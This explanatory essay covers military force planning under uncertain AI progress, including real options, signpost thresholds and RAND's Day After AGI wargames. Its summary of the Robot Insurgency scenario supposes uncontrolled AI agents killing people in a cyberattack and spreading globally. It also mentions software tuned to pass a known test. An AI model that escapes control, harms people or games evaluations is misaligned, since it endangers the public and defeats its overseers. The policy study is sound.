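Real options are a way to estimate what the ability to change is worth. A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. The economist Stewart Myers applied the idea to business investments in 1977. For example, an idle production line lets a factory's owner expand quickly. The owner compares the cost of keeping the line with the gain from using it and the chance that it will be worth using.

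Suppose the government adds modular aircraft and a spare production line to the mixed force. Paying for them lowers the force's score by 5 points in every future, but if AI improves fast, the line supplies more autonomous aircraft and adds 20 points. The mixed force's scores become 65, 65 and 75, and its largest regret falls from 30 to 15. By expected score, the additions are worth buying only if the government has more than a 25% chance of using them successfully. If the fast future has a 40% chance but the government would act in time in only half of those cases, the chance of success is 20% and the additions aren't worth buying.

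Companies can sometimes take these numbers from market prices, but combat power has no market price. Waiting is also less valuable when a rival may act first.

### What a plan could look like

A government could combine these methods by starting with the mixed force and planning how to change it. It would first buy what is useful whichever forecast proves right. Accurate, dated records help human analysts catch mistakes if AI improves slowly, and help train software if it improves fast. Both crewed and uncrewed units need munitions and communications that work under jamming. Planners can use test ranges with jammers, decoys and an opposing team to find out which weapons deserve more money. They still have to decide how much of each to buy, since all of these purchases cost money and a fourth year's supply of missiles, for example, may be worth much less than the first.

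The government would also pay to keep its options open. Modular designs let an air force replace a radio, sensor or computer without replacing the aircraft. Spare production capacity lets a government expand a fleet after it learns which design works. The government should also prepare for AI performing worse than expected, for example by keeping enough flying instructors to train more pilots.

Planners should delay commitments that are hard to reverse if they will soon have better evidence. They could order fighters in batches of 40 instead of committing to 400 at once, keep flying schools open for now, and avoid stockpiling a single model of drone. However, small orders usually cost more per aircraft, and shipyards lose skilled workers when orders stop.

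The government would use signposts to decide when to use its options and make the commitments it has delayed. The thresholds below are invented, but each is precise enough for an outsider to check whether it has been met.

| Signpost | Threshold | What the government then does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed jets fly exercises with their radio links cut | They complete 90 of 100 missions against an opposing team | Makes the next batch of fighters uncrewed |
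| Uncrewed jets face decoys they have not met before | Fewer than 80% of their chosen targets are correct in two exercises running | Stops new orders and keeps more crewed squadrons |
| A rival trains with large autonomous formations | Two independent sources confirm a formation of 500 or more | Starts the spare production line |

A threshold should be strict enough that luck rarely triggers a change, but not so strict that good weapons fail. If the 100 missions are independent, jets with a true completion rate of 80% would pass the first test less than 1% of the time, while jets with a true rate of 95% would pass about 99% of the time.

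Dewar and colleagues warn that signposts can be ambiguous or deliberately misleading. A rival could stage a formation flight with preset routes, and a manufacturer could tune its software to a test it knows is coming. Independent testers should therefore change the conditions each time. Scores on commercial AI tests can give an early hint, but they are a poor trigger for buying weapons because they don't measure performance against an enemy.

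### What RAND's Day After AGI exercises found

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to explore how officials might respond to a sudden AI crisis. In each two-hour game, set 12 to 18 months in the future, 10 to 16 people play a president's senior national security advisers or sometimes speak from their own expertise. Researchers record which questions the players try to answer and which capabilities and plans they wish they had.

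*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

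The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed, and some of these were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They therefore wanted better ways to trace an attack. They also identified what RAND calls "no-regret" responses, which would be useful whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The term is a slight overstatement, because the money for these measures might do more good elsewhere.

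In a companion report, also called *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says its system has passed a threshold for AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The players also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether such claims were true and whether a lead would last.

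The exercises are good evidence that officials would need certain information and that some choices conflict. They can't show how likely these crises are, because the designers decided what would happen. They also can't show which capabilities are worth buying, because players listed what they wished they had without having to fit it into a budget, and players in a game about rogue AI will naturally ask for defences against it.

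The players were also mostly analysts from RAND and other organisations, who filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs. Current or former senior officials filled only seven. Smith and colleagues say they would need more runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best. Even hundreds of runs would show only what players choose, and the researchers would need another way to work out whether those choices would succeed.

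### Could hedging lose a race?

In most futures, hedging with a mixed force means accepting a lower score than the best alternative, and the difference could decide a close contest. The mixed force scores 10 points less than the crewed force if AI improves slowly, and 30 less than the autonomous force if AI improves fast.

Suppose a force needs 75 points to win. The mixed force then loses in all three futures, while the crewed force wins in the slow one and the autonomous force wins in the fast one. If 60 points are enough, the mixed force wins in all three futures and each of the others wins in only two. The regret table doesn't show this difference because every point counts equally in it. Planners should decide how good a force has to be before they choose a hedge. If only an outstanding force can win, they may have to bet on one future.

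A race makes it more urgent to start work that takes a long time, such as building factories and test ranges and training people. It is a much weaker reason to commit early to one design. A country that rushed to buy 100,000 identical drones could lead in numbers for a few months, then find that the enemy had learned to jam them. Spare production capacity would help it catch up after such a mistake, so some hedges are useful even in a race.

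### Would anyone act on the signposts?

A signpost is useless if the organisation that should respond to it has a reason to ignore it. Dewar and colleagues recall that the US Army bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare in the 1920s, and that only the political skill of some officers kept the work going. Success can cause the same problem. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book with the same title as the earlier report, warns that the assumptions behind a successful plan can become impossible to challenge because everyone in the organisation accepts them.

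Even a legal threshold may not stop a programme. An American law requires the Pentagon to end a major weapons programme if its cost per unit rises by at least 50% over the original estimate, unless the defence secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security. The Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile crossed a cost threshold under this law in January 2024, and officials had to review the programme and defend it in public. That July the Pentagon certified the programme and let it continue, although its estimated cost had risen by 81%.

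A government that pays for the spare production line but ignores the signpost for starting it can end up worse off than if it had never paid for the line. If AI improves fast and nobody starts the line, the mixed force scores 55 and its regret is 35, compared with 30 without the line. In that future, the line lowers average regret only if the chance that the government would start it is more than one in four.

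To make action more likely, the government could publish its thresholds before anyone knows the results, and have testers from outside the service that owns the programme measure those results. It could also make funding for the next batch of crewed fighters lapse automatically once the uncrewed jets pass their test, unless the defence minister explains in public why it should continue. Ministers could still overrule the signpost, and should when it is wrong.

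Letting a service keep the savings from a programme it gives up can also reduce resistance. The US Marine Corps, for example, kept the savings from giving up its tanks. A service that expects to lose both the programme and the money has a strong reason to dispute the test.
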